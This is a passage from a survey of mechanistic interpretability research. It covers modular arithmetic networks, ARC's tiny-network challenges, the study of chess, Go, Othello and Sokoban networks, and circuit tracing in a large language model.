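*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier work had found no similarities across group tasks. Even for modular addition, some networks used half as many frequencies as there were numbers, while others used only a few. The paper argues that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions to modular addition. This is plausible for the clock and the pizza, since both place numbers on several circles and combine the evidence from all of them. Whether they count as two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how detailed the description is. This supports the view of Williams and colleagues that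 a network may have no single correct description.

When researchers studied networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime number, they found waves at every frequency, which made the method look much harder to interpret than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this complexity came from the way they analysed it. If investigators write the numbers as powers of one base and arrange them by exponent instead of by size, the network uses only a few frequencies, as in addition, and it multiplies by adding exponents on a circle. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5, the same answer as 12 − 7.

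This case is encouraging for anyone who suspects that a network's concepts are alien, because the right description turned out to be an old piece of mathematics. But the explanation depended heavily on having that description available, and nobody knows of a similar rearrangement that would simplify a network trained on prisoners' records.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Nanda and colleagues tested their account by measurement and intervention, not by proof. Anyone can check that the network adds correctly by running it on all 12,769 input pairs, so this doesn't require a proof. But a proof can help test whether an explanation captures why the network works.

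In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, then tried to prove how accurate the networks were. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, one way to do this is to run the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Someone who understands the network may be able to find a shorter proof. If she can show that attention always gives the most weight to the largest number, and that the rest of the network copies whichever number has the most weight, she can cover huge numbers of inputs at once.

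The result is a guarantee that the network is right at least a certain share of the time. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this tests both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, because a mistaken account of the network leads to a weak guarantee and a long-winded one leads to a long proof. Gross and colleagues found that more understanding gave shorter proofs and that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees, though they call the evidence preliminary.

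Their main obstacle was what they call structureless errors. An explanation always leaves out small deviations with no apparent pattern, and a proof has to allow for their worst possible combined effect. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 deviations of up to 0.01 each. If they all push the same way, they can add up to as much as 1, which could change the answer, but if their signs are random, the total will typically be about 0.1 or less. Ruling out the first possibility requires examining the deviations, and the proof is then no longer short.

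Gross and colleagues also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and they learned nothing substantially new about the networks from the proofs. Wu and colleagues later applied the method to networks trained on group operations. For larger networks, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that hold in typical cases.

### Networks with a few hundred weights

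The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use explanations of networks to detect dangerous AI behaviour, works on estimates of this kind. *AlgZoo* describes the test cases ARC released in January 2026, which are networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous networks and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

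ARC has an unusual standard for an explanation. It counts an estimate as an explanation only if the investigator deduces it from the network's structure, and calls this a *mechanistic estimate*. If she instead runs the network on 1,000 random inputs and finds that it gets 950 right, she has a good estimate of its accuracy but no idea why it is accurate. A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. If the network has to choose between ten positions, she could guess an accuracy of 10% without looking at its weights.

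ARC judges these estimates in two ways. One is to compare them with sampling, by asking which gets closer to the true accuracy for the same amount of computation. The other is *surprise accounting*, which adds up how much the explanation leaves to coincidence. The unit is the bit, which is the surprise of correctly calling one coin toss. Each check of the weights that happens to come out right adds to the total, and so does any remaining gap between the estimate and the true accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. Anything above that would be a coincidence that neither the explanation nor the training accounts for. (A later section covers the conjecture that such coincidences always have an explanation.)

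ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update the same hidden units after each one. The smallest network has two hidden units and ten weights, and its lists contain only two numbers, so it only has to find which one is smaller.

ARC built a version by hand in which every weight is 1 or −1. Given 3 and then 5, it works as follows:

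- After the 3: the first unit is 3, and the second is −3, which becomes 0
- After the 5: the first unit is −3 + 5 = 2, and the second is 3 − 5 = −2, which becomes 0
- Scores: 2 − 0 = 2 for the first position, and −2 + 0 = −2 for the second

The first position wins, which is where the 3 was. In effect, the network subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign.

The trained network does nearly the same thing, with about one error in 13,000. Like the toy parole network, it applies a different weighted sum in each region of possible inputs. It has six regions and is always right in four of them. In the other two, a pair of numbers that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. ARC used this difference to calculate an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as precisely by sampling would have taken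 tens of thousands of runs.

The surprise totals about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons in the four regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly applied about this much selection, so it regards the network as fully understood. But checking regions one by one works only for the tiniest networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list.

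| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How far ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Almost 100% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | "More-or-less" fully, with estimates about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Roles for 5 of the 16 hidden units, but no adequate estimate of accuracy |

ARC could work out what a few units do in the largest of these networks. One approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest input, and another measures how far the latest input exceeds it. Others approximate the largest number in the list with one item left out. For the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 3 or the 7 gives 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 7, which is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, though it needs 22 hidden units, compared with 16 in the trained network.

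That is a way to do the task, but it doesn't explain how the trained network does it. ARC couldn't match most of the trained units to its own, and most of the other 11 have dense connections that don't separate into parts. ARC also hadn't dealt with the errors in its approximations, which grow as the units become more complicated.

### Attempts since January

At least two readers took up the challenge. One found a simple formula, based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared, that closely fitted four of the hidden units. Another, Martin Keane, looked at which units drop to zero. When the largest number comes before the second-largest, each gap between them produces its own pattern of zeros. Once he knew the pattern, he could reduce the rest of the calculation to multiplication and addition. He acknowledged that he did not fully understand the network, and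 in late August 2026 *AlgZoo* still presented it as an open challenge.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made more progress with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), a paper from ARC, describes a way to estimate a network's average output without running the network. The method starts with the distribution of possible inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. On networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run.

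The method relies on the weights being random. The activations then roughly follow a bell curve, and the method only has to track the simplest departures from it. Training can make more complicated departures important, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't yet have a general way to find out which ones matter. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained networks with two layers, but *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) says that good estimates for trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models". The contest uses random networks, and ARC's methods break down on those too as the number of layers grows.

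Paul Christiano, who had suspected that the details of good reasoning are messy, returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says ARC is betting on two claims. The first is that even a model the size of GPT-5.6 has an explanation in principle. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising regularity they have found. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than training a model to produce the behaviour, and he puts the chance of that at "less than 50-50".

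### From sums to parole decisions

The addition network refutes the claim that nobody can ever find the mechanism of a trained network. The 432-weight network counts against the expectation that the mechanism follows easily from access to the weights. It uses fewer than 3,000 multiplications per answer, so someone doing one a second could work through the whole computation in under an hour. They would know every step and still be unable to say why the answers are usually right. McCluskey is right that nothing in the network is hidden, and Humphreys's argument about too many steps doesn't explain the difficulty.

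The network is also some evidence against Søgaard's conjecture that no small model is inference-opaque. He could reasonably reply that ARC asks for much more than he did, since it wants an estimate of accuracy and not just an explanation of why the network gives a certain output. But the people who have studied the network can't yet fully explain its outputs either.

Wolfram's prediction fits this case better than Lillicrap and Kording's argument would suggest. The task can be described briefly as "find the second-largest number", but researchers have not found a short description of the method the network learned. However, separately trained networks repeatedly learned to use circles and waves for modular addition, which Wolfram's account gives no reason to expect. Perhaps a network is more likely to learn a tidy method when the task has a lot of symmetry, as addition on a circle does. Too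 few cases have been worked out to be confident about this.

Researchers studying the addition network also had advantages they would lack with a parole network. They knew the right answer to every sum, and the network turned out to use identities that mathematicians already knew. A parole network learns from records that no theorem describes, and it may combine many weak patterns. Nanda and colleagues point out that their network solved its task with a single circuit, that larger models use more and bigger circuits, and that even this analysis took a lot of manual work.

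A network may not have learned what its designers think it learned. In a challenge set by the researcher Stephen Casper, contestants received a small transformer and had to find both its mechanism and the rule used to label its training data. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* reports that one team found the mechanism but not the rule, and argued that the network had never learned the rule. Researchers studying networks trained on arithmetic can usually start by assuming the intended rule, but anyone who did so here would have been looking for a rule the network had not learned.

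ARC's standard is in some ways stricter than the prisoner needs, because he is asking about only one decision. Meeting it also might not help him, since a computer could derive an excellent mechanistic estimate through calculations that no person could follow. ARC accepts this, and says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

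## What has been explained in networks that play games

No known theorem describes how to play Go well, so researchers who study a Go network can't start from a known answer, as they could with a network that does addition. But games are useful to study because their rules are exact, a strong program can check most claims about a position, and players have spent centuries naming the ideas they use. The best programs also outplay every human, so studying them tests whether people can understand a skill they don't have.

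### AlphaGo and move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. It combined trained networks with a search through possible continuations. A *policy network* gave each legal move a probability, which guided where the search looked first. A *value network* estimated who would win from the positions the search reached.

In simplified form, the search repeatedly examines the move with the highest total:

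average value so far + policy probability × √(all visits so far) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

Suppose the search has visited a familiar move 99 times and an odd one once. The policy network gave them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.01, and their average values are 0.50 and 0.70. The familiar move scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10 ÷ 100 = 0.56, and the odd one scores 0.70 + 0.01 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.75, so the search visits the odd move next. If its value stays high, it will get most of the visits, and the program will play it because it plays the most visited move.

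In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely played in that kind of position, and a commentator took it for a mistake. DeepMind's team found that the policy network had given a human player about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the move. So the team knew that the search had led AlphaGo to choose it despite that low estimate, and they could have listed the continuations that led to the choice. They didn't know what the value network was responding to in those positions. The same kind of evaluation failed in the fourth game, when AlphaGo's estimate of its chances stayed high for several moves after Lee had played the move that turned the game.

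In *Limits to Legibility*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit uses AlphaGo to distinguish reasoning that people can lay out from reasoning that they can't. The program's search is easy to lay out as a sequence of board positions. The network's evaluation of each position is more like a feeling, and it depends on a huge number of past games. Kulveit concludes that AlphaGo's reasoning is partly legible, but that the most important part is not. He adds that someone could have the program pick out a few continuations that happen to agree with the network's evaluation. These might convince a listener, who would still have only a superficial idea of why the network produced that evaluation.

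This is a good description of what DeepMind could say about move 37. But Kulveit is asking how a judgement depends on particular past games, which is the problem of tracing outputs to training data. An investigator can also ask what the network computes from the current position, without knowing which games it was trained on.

### Human ideas in a network that never saw a human game

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi entirely by playing against itself. If its network contains ideas that chess players recognise, it can't have copied them from human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) switched off the search and looked for such ideas in the network's activations.

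They took some of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for things like king safety. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained a probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. They repeated this for each of the network's 20 main layers and at many points in training.

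The probes could recover many of the concepts from the trained network, but did much worse on the raw board or on an untrained network. Accuracy typically stayed low for the first 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the preprint of the same title (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a probe halfway through the network accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score.

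One concept was whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Probes recovered it more accurately from deeper layers, which suggests that the network works out some consequences of the opponent's moves even without a search. A probe for Stockfish's score made errors that also suggest this. In 12 positions its prediction was far too favourable to White, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can leave out the rest of an unfinished exchange because its search will play it out, but AlphaZero's search may stop partway through one, so its network has to account for the moves that follow.

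These findings show only what information is present in the network. McGrath and colleagues say that their method finds correlations, not causes. The preprint explains that causes are hard to establish because an experimenter may be unable to change one fact about a position without changing another. For example, if a queen is shielding the king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

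The results count against Fazi's claim that human and machine abstractions have no common ground, but they support a weaker version of it. Some ideas about pawns were hard to recover at any layer. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to recover as training went on, then harder again as AlphaZero grew stronger. Most of the patterns the researchers found in the later layers when they weren't looking for a particular concept remain unexplained.

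McGrath and colleagues also trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a classic chess opening. Black has two main replies, which many experts now consider equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply more than 85%. Part of the reason a particular network prefers its reply may therefore be an accident of training rather than anything in the position.

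### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A probe can find only ideas that someone thought to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract ideas that human players lacked.

They started from positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one continuation to others. They then looked for a weighted sum of as few activations as possible that stayed higher along the preferred continuation than along the rejected ones, and treated each such sum as a candidate concept. For example, if two activations are 3 and 1 on the preferred continuation and 1 and 2 on a rejected one, the first activation is enough to tell the two continuations apart.

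Most of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar. To test usefulness, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it did better on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. A test for novelty removed 27.1% of the remainder, because activations from human games could account for them as well as activations from AlphaZero's games could.

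Four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and tried new puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards, a rise from 25% to 47%. The individual gains ranged from 6 to 42 percentage points. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

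In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoked a pawn move in front of Black's king, and then retreated to the same square. The detour matters because White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. That trade leaves White better if the pawn has advanced, because Black's king is exposed, but lost if it hasn't. A strong player can check and dispute this account, so it gives reasons for the move.

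The experiment is only a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. It had four participants and no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though Schut and colleagues think this is less likely because grandmasters already do so routinely. Because the filters kept so few candidates, we can infer little from the result about how much of AlphaZero's other knowledge people could learn.

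The researchers also struggled to describe the concepts they had taught. They say one concept is roughly about manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label like this oversimplifies. The grandmasters seem to have learned the ideas from examples, much as Kuhn thought people could learn a term that has no translation. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand unfamiliar concepts, but it is far from an explanation of how the network computes them.

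Some evidence suggests that the method finds sums that matter to AlphaZero's choices. In an earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) strengthened strategic concepts in the network's activations, and it solved more puzzles that required those concepts. That test used concepts people had already labelled. Schut and colleagues cite move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only machines had, but they studied a chess network, so their results don't show what AlphaGo's networks represented in that position.

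### Looking ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its recent networks are transformers that keep a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what the network represents about a single square. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a design of this kind also made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, enough to score about 64% against a previously equal opponent.

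In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's network looks ahead when its search is off. They chose puzzles where the best line was clear and ran for three moves, with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. They changed the network's activations on one square at a time. Changes on the square where the follow-up would land often made the network much less likely to find the first move. They also found attention components that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the follow-up with 92% accuracy.

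This is better evidence than the AlphaZero probes, because the interventions show that the network uses the information. It establishes a general ability to look ahead, but only in positions selected because looking ahead was likely to help. Diogo Cruz reported in 2025 that how much the network looks ahead depends heavily on the position, although information about moves up to seven ahead can affect its choice. Elias Sandmann and colleagues found in the same year that middle layers sometimes contain the right solution to a puzzle and later layers override it. The last layers tend to favour safety over attack.

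Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, came closer to explaining a single move. They replaced the parts of Leela's network with approximations made of more readable features, then changed these features to see how they affected each move. In the position they examined most closely, White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, which a bishop protects. Without search, the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for a different queen capture.

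| Change to the activations | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block three features from passing on the bishop's control of the mating square | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice those features' contribution | 0.7% |
| Mark the mating square as defended by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature that detects White's pawn on g2, next to the queen | 90.6% |

The second and fourth changes fit how a chess player would explain the mate: the bishop protects the queen, and the rook can't capture it. The third row looks more dramatic but is weaker evidence, because subtracting a contribution twice reverses it instead of removing it, which may push the activations into a state that no real position produces.

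The last row is the most interesting, because the g2 pawn has nothing to do with the mate. Taking the real pawn off the board had almost the same effect as removing the feature. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence. Part of their explanation is that the pawn protects White's queen, so the network favours moving the queen when the pawn is gone. But the probability of the other queen capture fell from 26.1% to 0.3%. They also think the network relocates a threat from Black's rook, but introducing that threat directly lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture only from 35.8% to 32.6%. Their results show that the pawn distracts the network, but the reason is much less clear.

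Even so, this mechanism partly explains one decision of a very strong network, including a mistake. Lin and colleagues also compared the top two moves in many positions and found that the two moves shared only 7% of their important features on average, so the network seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel. In another position, they recovered the look-ahead that Jenner's team had found. They acknowledge that some features remain uninterpretable and that their labels for tactical features are imperfect. For example, when the feature labelled "opponent's queen threatens checkmate" was active, the label was right 67% of the time.

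Other work isolates smaller behaviours. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that one attention component in Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves, helped to suppress aimless knight moves.

### A board that nobody described

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. In Othello, players place discs on a board and flip any enemy discs caught in a line between two of their own. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, and the network's only task was to predict a legal next move.

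Li's team found that a probe could recover the state of each square from the activations with an error of about 1.7%. When they changed the activations to flip a disc, the network's predictions switched to moves legal on the altered board, even for boards that can't arise in a real game. So the network contained something like a board and used it to predict moves.

The probe had to be a small neural network, because a plain weighted sum was wrong about a fifth of the time. Li's team had asked whether each disc was black or white. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues asked instead whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a weighted sum worked very well. The network has to predict moves for both sides, and by representing the discs this way it can treat every turn alike. As with multiplication modulo a prime, the network had looked more complicated than it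 was because the investigators had described it in the wrong terms.

Finding the board inside the network doesn't explain how the network works out which moves are legal. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted decision trees that predict a unit's activation from the state of the board. They turned the trees into readable rules, such as "active when a diagonal move becomes legal here". An earlier analysis by some of the same researchers described the network as a bag of many narrow rules. A programmer would write one short procedure that checks all eight directions from a square. On this account, the network does a simple job in a roundabout way, somewhat as Wolfram would expect.

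Othello-GPT's training also rewarded legal moves rather than good ones, so the network offers no insight into strategy. But the finding about boards isn't limited to Othello. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* mentions that Adam Karvonen found a board representation in a network trained only on lists of chess moves, and showed that the network uses it.

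### Planning in Sokoban

The fullest account of a game-playing network concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play Sokoban by trial and error, without giving it a search algorithm or a model of the game. The network solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving, which suggested that it was planning.

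In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for the plan by training probes on the activations for each square. The probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. These predictions formed routes, which developed before the player moved. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the player often followed it.

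Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues described how a network of this kind, with about 1.3 million weights, builds its routes. In outline:

- One group of activations has a value for every square, and a high value means "a box will be pushed right from here". Other groups cover the other directions.
- If a box can move right, the value at its square rises. The weights then copy this activity one square to the right, and repeat the step.
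- Other weights extend a route backwards from the target until the two ends meet.
- If a route hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it.
- Where two routes compete, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

None of these steps is planning, so this is a cognitive reduction in the same sense as minimax, except that nobody designed it. The network's method resembles *bidirectional search*, a textbook method that works from both ends of a problem. It differs in that the network handles each box separately instead of representing the whole warehouse as one state, and each layer keeps its own version of the plan.

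This account explains a general ability, and it also helps explain individual moves, because an investigator can read off the route that a move belongs to. Taufeeque and colleagues call it partial, since they didn't account for all the network's weights. Their task may also have been easier than explaining a Go network, because a Sokoban plan is a set of paths, which the network stores in the same layout as the warehouse floor. Nobody knows whether a judgement such as "Black's position is slightly better" has a comparable layout.

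### Defeats that nobody predicted

A 2021 challenge on the forum LessWrong was to understand everything that the best Go program has learned. Someone who succeeded should be able to write a new program that plays the same way, without copying the weights, and predict how the original would respond to strategies it had never faced.

Some readers doubted that the goal made sense. One suggested that much of a program's knowledge might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, with weights that nobody could compress. Another example was chess endgame tables, which list the result of every position with a few pieces left. The tables for up to seven pieces cover more than 400 trillion positions. A person can learn the short procedure that builds them but can't hold their contents in mind. A more modest goal would be a method that explains each decision on request, without contradicting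 itself across decisions.

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program to beat KataGo, the leading open-source Go program. The attacker lost to human amateurs, but its best version won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

The winning trick is simple. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker builds a small group inside KataGo's area and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo keeps rating its position as winning until just before it loses the ring. After the researchers studied these games, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

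People found this weakness by training an opponent, not by reading the weights. Inspection might also have found it, but nobody had examined KataGo's network nearly as closely as Taufeeque's team examined the Sokoban network. The weakness shows that superhuman play is poor evidence that a network judges unusual positions well. It also shows the limits of commentary, since an expert could have explained thousands of KataGo's moves correctly without suspecting that it misjudges rings.

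The fault is easy to describe in terms of behaviour, but its mechanism has been harder to identify. One suspicion was that KataGo loses track of information around a loop because its layers pass it only between neighbouring points. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They also trained KataGo against the attacks, but newly trained attackers beat both the transformer and the retrained KataGo.

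### What human players learned

Go professionals learned from the programs without any account of how the programs worked. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality had changed little for decades, then improved markedly after programs overtook humans. Players also made more moves not seen in earlier games, and these new moves became better on average, so they weren't only memorising the programs' moves.

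The timing suggests that access to the programs helped players more than seeing their moves. AlphaGo's games against Lee were public from March 2016, and anyone could copy its moves. But in a separate analysis, Shin and two colleagues found that players improved clearly only after open-source programs became available in late 2017. Players could then enter any position, see the estimated chance of winning after each move, and follow the continuations behind the estimate. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied about 750,000 professional moves from before and after the release of such programs. They also found that players made fewer and smaller mistakes after the release, and that younger players improved more.

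This suggests that access to analysis mattered more than the moves alone, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Players may have needed a year or two to absorb AlphaGo's games, and the later programs supplied far more examples. The analysis is also closer to Kulveit's legible half of AlphaGo than to an explanation of the network. A player can see from it that one move wins 4% more often than another and what might follow, but she has to work out why herself.

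Newer tools try to explain the networks' play in words. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) maps the tension in a position by linking groups of stones and contested areas, using KataGo's predictions of who will control each point. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) introduces BinProp, a method that explains moves in ordinary language by finding concepts that appear more often in winning positions than in losing ones. Such concepts can give a player good reasons for a move but, like Fan Hui's commentaries on AlphaGo, they may not reflect how the network chose it.

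## What has been explained in large language models

A large language model processes text as a series of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It generates text by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Researchers have less to guide them than with a chess network, because a language model may use the same weights to produce a recipe, add two numbers and refuse a dangerous request. They must discover which ideas the model represents before they can work out how it combines them.

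### Why single neurons mislead

Hidden units, which specialists also call neurons, are harder to interpret in a language model than in the toy parole network, where each had a single function. In a language model, as in other trained networks, one neuron often helps to represent several unrelated features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attribute this partly to *superposition*, which means that the network represents more features than it has neurons.

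An invented example shows how two neurons can hold three features. Each feature is a pattern of two values:

- Dogs: 1 and 0
- Taxes: −0.5 and 0.87
- Rain: −0.5 and −0.87

To measure a feature, we multiply each neuron's value by the feature's value for that neuron, add the results and replace a negative total with zero. When a text is about taxes, the neurons' values are −0.5 and 0.87. The total for taxes is 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1, while the totals for dogs and rain are both −0.5, which becomes 0. Later layers can therefore distinguish the three topics. But an investigator who looked only at the first neuron couldn't distinguish taxes from rain, because its value is −0.5 for both.

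This arrangement causes errors when topics occur together. A text about a tax on dogs gives 0.5 and 0.87, so both topics measure 0.5 instead of 1. Such errors are tolerable if most features are absent most of the time, just as most topics are absent from any one page of text.

### From activations to a trace

Researchers usually look for these patterns with a sparse autoencoder. This small network learns a long list of patterns, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each set of activations by adding up a few of them. Its training minimises this sum:

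squared error of the rebuilt activations + penalty × total strength of the patterns used

The penalty keeps the number of patterns small, but Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that it has side effects. One is that the autoencoder underestimates how strong a pattern is. If the true strength is 1 and the penalty is 0.2, the sum in the formula is smallest when the autoencoder gives a strength of 0.9. A person then labels each pattern after reading texts in which it is active, and the label may be too broad, too narrow or wrong.

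Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the dictionary against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial data from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but the result is a good reason not to trust a dictionary just because its entries are readable.

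A dictionary lists a model's parts but doesn't show how they interact. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed a method called circuit tracing to find this out. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built the tools on an 18-layer model, and Lindsey's team then applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They trained a network similar to a sparse autoencoder to reproduce what the neurons send to later layers. They then substituted its 30 million features for the neurons, which produced a *replacement model* that does roughly what the original does but has more readable parts.

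The replacement's features never reproduce the neurons' output perfectly, so the team adds an *error node* for each gap. This node makes up the difference on that prompt but has no interpretation. The replacement also copies the original model's attention pattern for the prompt, so nobody can learn from it why the model attended to one word and not another.

Once the attention pattern is fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1. The researchers trace these contributions back from the output and draw them as an *attribution graph*, with features as points and contributions as lines. The graph is far too big to read, so they remove the weak lines and group features with similar meanings by hand. The removed lines might matter in combination,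 and another team might group the features differently.

All of this describes the replacement model, which might reach the same output as the original by different steps, like the chess program that looks its moves up in a table. The last stage is therefore to suppress or add a group of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as expected from the graph. One weakness is that some of these tests need unnaturally large changes. To make the model give synonyms instead of antonyms, for instance, Lindsey and colleagues had to add the synonym features at six times their natural strength. Another is that they hold some activations at fixed values during a test, which guarantees part of the agreement with the graph. They therefore rely mostly on how the model's actual output changes.

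### Capitals, rhymes and sums

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out the state first and then the capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

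This is good evidence for the two-step account, because there would be no reason to expect Sacramento if the model had only memorised a sentence. But the graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two steps. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like these in almost every prompt they studied.

Their second case was a rhyming couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, though the researchers had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then choose a rhyme. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model end the line with "habit" and change the words in the middle to suit. Suppressing them at any other token had no effect. In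 25 other poems, the researchers added a planned word of their own choice, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their dictionary lacked the features.

To add 36 and 59, the model runs two calculations in parallel. In the approximate one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which handles only the last digits, a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 activates one for sums ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised table. The model answers 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

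The same 6-and-9 feature was also active in texts that don't look like sums, such as a list of references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so the feature helped the model predict that volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A mechanism found in one prompt can therefore explain part of what happens in another, which matters if explaining a model is to take less work than listing its outputs.

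### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there they say they have captured only a small fraction of what the model does. When a graph does give insight, someone with practice can usually see the overall picture within one or two hours. Their most consistent finding was the model's complexity. They write that its mechanisms "can apparently only be faithfully described using an overwhelmingly large causal graph". Hendrycks and Hiscott predicted a similar result for attempts to build an account out of small parts.

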